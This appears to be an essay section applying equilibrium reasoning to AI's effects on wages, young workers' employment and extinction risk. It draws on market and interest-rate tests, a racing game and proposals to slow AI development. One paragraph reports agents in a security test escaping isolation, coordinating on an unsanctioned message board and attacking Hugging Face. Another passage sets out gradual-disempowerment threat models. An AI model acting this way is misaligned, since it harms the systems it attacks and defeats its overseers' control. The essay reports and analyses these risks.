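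Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out where such an economy ends up. He assumes that AI can do all valuable work with enough computing, and that the supply of computing grows without limit. Some work, such as producing energy, is a bottleneck that has to expand if the economy is to keep growing. Comparative advantage might seem to reserve some of it for people, but there are only so many people, and if they alone produced the energy, they would hold back everything else. So AI does bottleneck work as well, even if people continue to do some of it. An hour of that work is then worth the computing it saves:

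wage = A × CEU

In the formula, CEU, or "compute-equivalent units," is the amount of computing needed to replace the worker in whichever task requires the most, and A is the extra output from one more unit of computing. In the basic model both settle at fixed values, so pay stops growing while the economy keeps growing, and labour's share of income approaches zero. In a second version, AI also does science, which makes each unit of computing more productive over time. The formula then implies that pay also rises, though more slowly than output.

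Restrepo argues that total wages cannot fall below their level before AI, although workers with particular skills can lose. He imagines some workers leaving to set up a zone without AI, where they produce and earn what they did before. If the economy is efficient and they stay, their work must be worth at least as much in the economy with AI. The argument fails if the zone also needs land or energy and has to bid for them against data centres. Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* identifies this as the real economic danger. Restrepo thinks the danger is limited, because AI would also help to expand the supply of land and energy.

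Very low wages therefore require both AI that can do everything and scarcity of something else, such as energy, which is the first bottleneck Cowen lists. Scarce energy slows AI down and creates jobs in Houston, but it also makes it possible for workers as a whole to end up worse off.

Cowen's remark in The Economist responds to a similar argument, that the ceiling on pay will fall as AI improves until only owners of capital have much income. He replied that change will be slower than the technology permits, which addresses when this might happen but not whether it will. His column gives a better answer, that people still prefer to watch human chess players and will probably want human artists too. Restrepo anticipates this and argues that enough computing can make up for a missing human touch, for instance with an AI therapist that never tires and knows the patient perfectly. If he is wrong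 and some customers want a person no matter what AI can do, those workers' pay has no such ceiling and can rise with their customers' wealth. It is unclear how many people could earn a living this way.

### Speed, training and the direction of technology

The transition to a tolerable economic equilibrium can still be miserable. Roberts asked Cowen about the millions of people who drive taxis and trucks. Cowen replied that truckers also load cargo and deal with customers, and that he expected cheap driverless cars to arrive within ten years, but not all within two or three months. About taxis he said, "It's not completely obvious to me what the equilibrium there looks like," but he thought it would be fine if the job disappeared entirely.

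In Restrepo's model, if computing is scarce, firms automate each task gradually as they can afford to, which gives workers time to move to other work. If computing is plentiful but the algorithm for a task is missing, firms automate the task as soon as someone finds one, and the workers' pay can drop suddenly. The bottlenecks Cowen describes make gradual change more likely, but they may not protect every occupation, especially one done entirely on a computer.

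Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, describes such a workplace in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026). He believes that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council's staff of about 35 did, and that AI could do 95 percent of his first job there, as a junior staffer in the 1990s. It could not do the chair's job, which consists mostly of meetings, speeches and briefing the president. Furman credits his junior years with making him who he is, and he asks what will happen to people who learn by doing that work.

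In his column, Cowen advises young people to master AI tools and look for "messy" jobs with many changing parts. On EconTalk he proposed devoting a third of college course time to using AI. This may help a graduate compete for the remaining jobs, but it leaves open who will pay beginners while they learn judgment. A firm that trains juniors bears the cost, and its rivals can hire them afterwards. If AI removes the routine work that used to cover that cost, every firm may prefer to leave training to the others, which would be a bad equilibrium.

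Acemoglu's objection is about which technologies companies choose to build. In Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026), he told Cowen that automation has brought shared prosperity only while other technologies also created new tasks for workers. Such tasks account for about 40 to 50 percent of the work Americans now do. When American carmakers brought in robots, welders' and painters' wages fell. Japanese and South Korean carmakers brought in robots too, but redesigned jobs to create new tasks. Acemoglu wants more "pro-worker AI," which would help workers such as nurses and electricians do things they could not do before.

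Cowen answered that the new tasks often come from machines as well, and Acemoglu agreed. Cowen also asked how often automation had reduced real wages overall in rich countries since the Second World War. Acemoglu said one could not tell from the overall record, because it mixes the effects of automation with those of new tasks. Cowen pointed out that labour's share of US income has fallen only from 62 to 60 percent after adjusting for stock-based pay. He said he would be "shocked" if AI did not add at least half a percentage point to productivity growth, as the computer boom of the late 1990s had. Acemoglu said he would raise his own low estimate, though not radically.

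Hendrickson's argument offers Cowen some further support, because cheaper labour gives firms a reason to invent tasks that use it. But relative wages have to fall first in that account, and firms may not invent the new tasks quickly.

### The data to mid-2026

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found no evidence of widespread job displacement in US payroll records through June 2026. This counts against a sudden collapse in employment, but it does not yet refute Amodei's 2025 forecast, which had a five-year horizon.

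The fall in labour's share of income that Cowen described to Acemoglu is small, and even a large fall would not necessarily lower pay. *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (Tabarrok 2026) discusses an extreme scenario by Anthropic's economists in which labour's share falls from 60 to 45.2 percent by 2030. GDP in that scenario is 32.4 percent higher than it would be without AI, so total labour income is about the same as it would be without AI (0.452 × 1.324 ≈ 0.60).

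The clearest sign of trouble is among young workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use records from the payroll company ADP to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sort occupations into five groups by exposure, a measure of how much of the work AI could do or speed up. From ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to June 2026, total employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent, and employment in the most exposed group rose by about 4 percent.

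For workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the most exposed groups was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Firms are mostly hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them, so layoff counts miss the change. The declines are concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks, and employment is flat or rising where they use it to complement workers.

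Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Part of it began before ChatGPT, and it shrinks when they account for education. It is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Fortune (2026) lists other causes that critics suspect, including interest rates, overhiring by technology companies and remote work. Cowen's column cites a study that found working from home mattered more than AI. But the gap in the ADP data persists after controlling for remote work and interest rates, and it kept widening long after rates peaked, so AI probably explains at least part of it.

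The study is weaker evidence about new jobs because its main sample contains only firms that lasted the whole period, most of them fairly large. The result holds when firms can enter and leave the sample, but ADP's clients may not represent new businesses, where Cowen expects much of the hiring.

Cowen's growth forecast will take longer to test. Productivity growth often moves by more than half a point for reasons unrelated to AI, so a few years of data are not enough to tell whether he is right. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* also cautions that current data are weak signals about the future.

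They are weakest on the wage ceiling, which applies fully only once AI can do all valuable work. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, reports that firms have so far adjusted mainly through employment rather than base pay, which excludes bonuses and shares. Evidence on Furman's question about training should come sooner. The 22-year-olds whom firms did not hire in 2026 will be 30 in 2034. If AI still cannot do senior jobs by then, employers will find out whether anyone has learned to do them.

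## Forecasts of human extinction

Some AI researchers fear that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In popular debate, people call such an outcome "doom" and exchange estimates of its probability, P(doom). Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Geoffrey Hinton called 10 percent "not unreasonable," but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

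Since 2023, Cowen has argued against forecasts that AI will cause human extinction. He does not use the phrase "solve for the equilibrium" in his two main pieces on the subject, and only part of what he wrote there reflects the idea behind it.

### What Cowen argued in 2023

Cowen (2023) set out his view in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, a Marginal Revolution post from March of that year, which The Free Press later reprinted. He argued that nobody in the early days of printing had any real idea of what it would bring, including the scientific revolution and the writings of Lenin and Hitler. He concluded that people should respond to AI with "radical agnosticism" and consider every specific scenario, including extinction, "pretty unlikely." He also suspected that pessimists talk themselves into their view because destruction is easier to describe than a working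 future.

Most living Americans had known only their country's dominance and an absence of radical technological change. Cowen thought that radical change was coming whatever anyone did, and that American dominance might end too. In his view, the United States therefore could not choose "ongoing stasis" by holding back. If Americans waited, he argued, they would get a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. He also did not expect countries to stop together, since they could not even revive the World Trade Organization or end the war in Ukraine.

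In November 2023, just after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, Cowen returned to the subject in a Bloomberg column, which Advisor Perspectives republished. He wrote that people should ask, "We're not going to stop AI, so what should we do?" instead of asking for P(doom). His answer was to make AI safer. He also thought AI more likely to lower total existential risk than to raise it, because better science helps against dangers such as pandemics, though he granted that nobody can measure this.

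Cowen's argument about China is in the spirit of his maxim. He names the actors, asks what one would do if another stopped, and compares a world with American AI to the world that would exist without it, as he had asked the critics of immunity passports to do. He does none of this when he appeals to uncertainty. That appeal also undermines his other arguments, because "no government will cooperate" is a prediction about the politics of a radical technology, as was his forecast the same month that the Great Firewall would collapse. The maxim cannot be applied to AI if nobody can foresee how people will respond to it.

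### The replies

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied within days. He accused Cowen of the "safe uncertainty fallacy", which is to reason that because nobody can predict anything about a situation, it will be fine. If astronomers saw an alien starship approaching Earth, he argued, nobody would know what it was going to do, but that would be no reason to relax.

Simple addition supports Alexander's argument. If AI could cause extinction in twenty different ways, each with a 1 percent chance, and no two could happen together, the total risk would be 20 percent, even though each was unlikely. The chances of good outcomes can add up in the same way, so uncertainty alone justifies neither comfort nor alarm. But Cowen had written that standing still was impossible, not that AI would be fine, and Alexander's reply does not address Cowen's point.

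Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, accepted Cowen's agnosticism for most technologies but not for AI that surpasses people. He thinks Cowen treats survival as the default and doom as the result of a long chain of special assumptions. Mowshowitz thinks that once the most capable minds are no longer human, most outcomes are terrible for people, and that this conclusion holds even if many of the detailed assumptions are wrong. This is a better kind of answer because it describes where a whole class of futures ends up. It still needs an explanation of what would push people aside, since an AI that is cleverer than its owners but reliably follows their instructions might leave them in charge.

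Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, accepts much more of Cowen's case. He agrees that the United States must stay ahead of China and that a halt would not last. He notes that the superpowers could safely cut their arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of warheads, so a cheat who built a few more would have gained little. Where weapons are few or the technology is changing fast, a cheat can overtake everyone. He thinks this applies to AI, because better chips and algorithms make it easier every year to build a powerful model.

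But he also compares AI to nuclear weapons because a country that builds either needs to be sure that it controls what it has built. In 2023 nobody knew how to control AI systems more capable than people, so he proposed a huge research effort on alignment, modelled on the American programme that sped up Covid vaccines, along with independent auditors. AI companies would promise not to release a model that the auditors found capable of catastrophic damage until it passed safety checks.

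This reply is the hardest for Cowen to dismiss, because it assumes that rivals will keep going and concerns how carefully they do so. Cowen supports alignment research and has helped to fund it, so he and Aschenbrenner differ mainly over how urgent and how large it should be. But Aschenbrenner's plan has its own equilibrium problem. If checks delay a release, a company that skips them gains ground, and the others may feel they have to skip them too. He expected public alarm to hurt careless companies, but that would help only if the alarm came before the catastrophe.

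### The market test

Cowen has also asked whether AI pessimists act on their beliefs. In the Bloomberg column, he observed that doom "does not show up in market prices." He reasoned that if AI were going to end the world, investors could probably profit beforehand from turbulence and falling shares. Yet the pessimists he asked had almost never changed their portfolios. This is also equilibrium reasoning, though without the phrase, because informed people who expected a disaster would trade on it until prices reflected it.

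In August 2026, Cowen (2026), in *Mistakes in financial economics*, challenged worriers to buy puts, contracts that pay out when a price falls below a set level. He argued that only people's shorts, or bets on a fall, "reveal your true soul," and that owning AI shares does not count because someone who is wrong about everything can still earn a normal return on them.

Matthew Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, answered that the investment advice he gets from people worried about AI is mostly bullish. They told him to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, which paid off, and some recommend contracts that pay out if the whole stock market soars. They think AI will transform the economy and that this might lead to extinction. For an ordinary investor, the economic transformation matters more than the risk of extinction.

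Suppose shares triple if AI goes well and become worthless if it kills everyone. To someone who puts the chance of doom at 5 percent, $100 of shares is worth $285 on average (0.95 × 300). At 85 percent, it is worth $45. The break-even point is 67 percent, so a person can be very afraid of AI and still expect to profit from buying shares. Yglesias finds it "a little embarrassing" for people worried about AI that their view is so hard to tell apart from optimism.

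Cowen regards puts as insurance rather than gambling. But insurance is useful when money will be worth more to its owner after a disaster than before. That holds for a disaster people survive, such as an AI-assisted attack that wrecks the banking system, but not for extinction. His challenge is therefore fair to anyone who predicts a series of smaller disasters first, but it has little force against someone who expects a boom and then a sudden end.

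Bullish bets on AI can also lose money. Aschenbrenner later founded Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that invests in AI. Cowen reported in The Free Press that it lost $35 billion in two weeks of July 2026.

Investors worry about AI for reasons other than extinction. Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026) describes how they first feared that the technology would disappoint. Early in 2026, they feared instead that it would work so well it would ruin software companies. By September, they feared that AI shares were overpriced and that too much of the economy depended on them.

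### What interest rates can show

Bond prices offer a test that does not depend on anybody's willingness to bet on a crash. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed it in 2023. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. In both cases lenders want a higher return before they will part with their money, and the real interest rate, which is the rate after subtracting expected inflation, goes up. In a simple form:

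r = p + d + a × g

Here r is the real interest rate and p is impatience, the extra return people want merely for waiting. The yearly chance of extinction is d, and lenders want compensation for it because they cannot spend a repayment if they are dead. The growth of consumption is g, and a measures how strongly people prefer smooth consumption to a lean year followed by a rich one. With p = 1 percent and a = 1, the formula gives:

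| What people expect | Growth (g) | Yearly chance of extinction (d) | Real interest rate (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | 2% | 0% | 3% |
| Boom | 10% | 0% | 11% |
| Ordinary growth and possible doom | 2% | 3% | 6% |

Expectations of rapid growth and of extinction both raise interest rates, so a high rate doesn't show which of the two people expect. A rate of 6 percent could also reflect expected growth of 5 percent and no risk of extinction. A low rate is more informative because it is evidence against both. Yglesias made a similar point when he wrote that "bond interest rates would go to the moon" if everyone expected either riches or ruin. Cowen (2026) shared the remark without comment in *Wednesday assorted links*.

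They had not done so by 2025, when inflation-protected 30-year US government bonds paid roughly 2.5 percent a year above inflation. With the same values of p and a, this leaves 1.5 percent for growth and extinction together. The rate was about a percentage point higher than in early 2023, but government borrowing could explain the increase as well as AI could.

How much this proves depends on how large a risk people worried about extinction have in mind. A 3 percent yearly chance of extinction adds up to 46 percent over 20 years, and bond investors evidently did not expect that. Aschenbrenner's own estimate in 2023 was about 5 percent over 20 years. Spread evenly, that is roughly 0.26 percent a year, which would raise the interest rate by about a quarter of a percentage point, too little to distinguish from other influences on it. Even Hubinger's 10 percent in a decade would add only about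 one point. Interest rates can be evidence against near-certain early extinction, but they can't rule out a 5 percent chance, which would still be a dreadful risk.

### When adjustment fails

Most equilibrium reasoning assumes that people will be around to adjust. Drivers on a slow highway try another road, and the owner of a rusting hammer can oil it. After extinction, no one is left to correct the mistake. Cowen's historical examples, such as fire and printing, have the same limitation because humanity survived them.

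Forecasters can still learn from smaller disasters. Harford describes a project involving Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, in which AI systems estimate the chances of disasters of various sizes, starting with a thousand deaths. They estimate that the chance of AI killing about a billion people is below 0.5 percent by 2030 and below 5 percent by 2050. People can check the forecasts of smaller disasters and use the results to judge the forecasts of larger ones, which helps if smaller disasters usually come first.

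One such warning came in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a security test. The independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. An AI system that responds to its situation and to other systems belongs on the list of actors in step two. The forecaster then has to guess the system's motives, which is harder than guessing those of a state government such as New Jersey's.

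AI could lead to disaster without attacking anyone. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, makes an equilibrium argument for worrying about this, although Cowen had no part in it. Governments and companies look after people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI becomes better and cheaper in each of these roles, a company that keeps its human staff will lose business to one that does not, and a state that relies on human officials will fall behind its rivals. As wages shrink relative to the economy, which happens in Restrepo's model, governments collect more of their revenue from machines and have less reason to listen to citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that live off oil and can neglect their people. Each step is a sensible response to the one before, but together they could leave people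 permanently without influence.

The best reply is that people can matter without working. Pensioners produce little, yet democratic governments treat them well because they vote, and shareholders collect profits from companies they do not run. If AI systems do what their owners want, they could also warn people that they are losing control and help them prevent it. Slow institutions, which Cowen expects to be common, would give them time. This reply is convincing for citizens with secure votes and some property, but much less so for people with neither. Even secure votes depend on soldiers and police who would refuse to help a government cancel an election. Replacing them with obedient machines would remove that protection, so aligned AI alone would not be enough to protect people.

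### Whether rivals will slow down

Competition can also lead to a bad resting point more quickly. Imagine two AI companies competing for a prize worth 100. They split it evenly if both race or both pace themselves, but a company that races alone gets 80. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys the prize is 2 percent if both pace themselves, 6 percent if one races and 10 percent if both do. One company's expected winnings are then:

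| | The other company paces itself | The other company races |
|---|---|---|
| It paces itself | 49 | 18.8 |
| It races | 75.2 | 45 |

Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 45, although both would prefer the 49 they would get if both paced. They also ignore the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else, much as drivers ignore the delay they cause others. If a rule with inspections cut the lone racer's share to 51, racing alone would bring only 47.9, and pacing would be the better choice for both.

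In his August 2026 column for The Free Press, Cowen wrote that "not much" could stop or significantly slow AI. He reasoned that the foundations of AI would survive even a crash, as Amazon and Google survived the dot-com bust. That autumn, the leading AI companies themselves began asking to go slower, which was a harder test of his view of rivals.

In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, and Axios reported that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him. In November, Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. The law would also let the government block risky training, and it would make companies wait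 perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI #197* that Amodei also listed steps Anthropic had already taken on its own.

Most of this is to be expected from the table. A company in a race wants a rule that binds everyone, and it gives up little by asking for one. Anthropic's own steps are better evidence that a competitor will accept some disadvantage on its own, though they fall far short of leaving the race.

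Such a law has powerful opponents. Smith (2026), in *Roundup #88*, puts the Trump administration first among them, because it fears that slower AI would mean slower growth. Yglesias thinks people who reason this way are making a partial-equilibrium mistake. A static forecaster would subtract AI investment, which a Goldman Sachs estimate quoted by the Clark Center Forum puts at 1.8 percent of US GDP in 2026, without accounting for the resources moving to other uses. Electricians could wire other buildings, and savers could lend to other businesses. Yglesias is probably right about where the economy would settle, though a sudden stop could cause a recession first. A slowdown that companies expected would be easier to absorb.

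China is the harder part of the test. Axios reported that after a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control." Voice of America reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement to keep people involved in military decisions, but the agreement appeared in no written statement.

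Cowen was therefore wrong to say in 2023 that international cooperation was not on the table, or at least he is wrong now. He is still right that nobody has agreed to stop. The proposals would require less than a stop, and Amodei opposes a general pause. A wait of 60 to 90 days might be acceptable while American companies keep a large lead, but several waits in a row could use up that lead unless China accepted similar ones and each side could verify that the other was complying.
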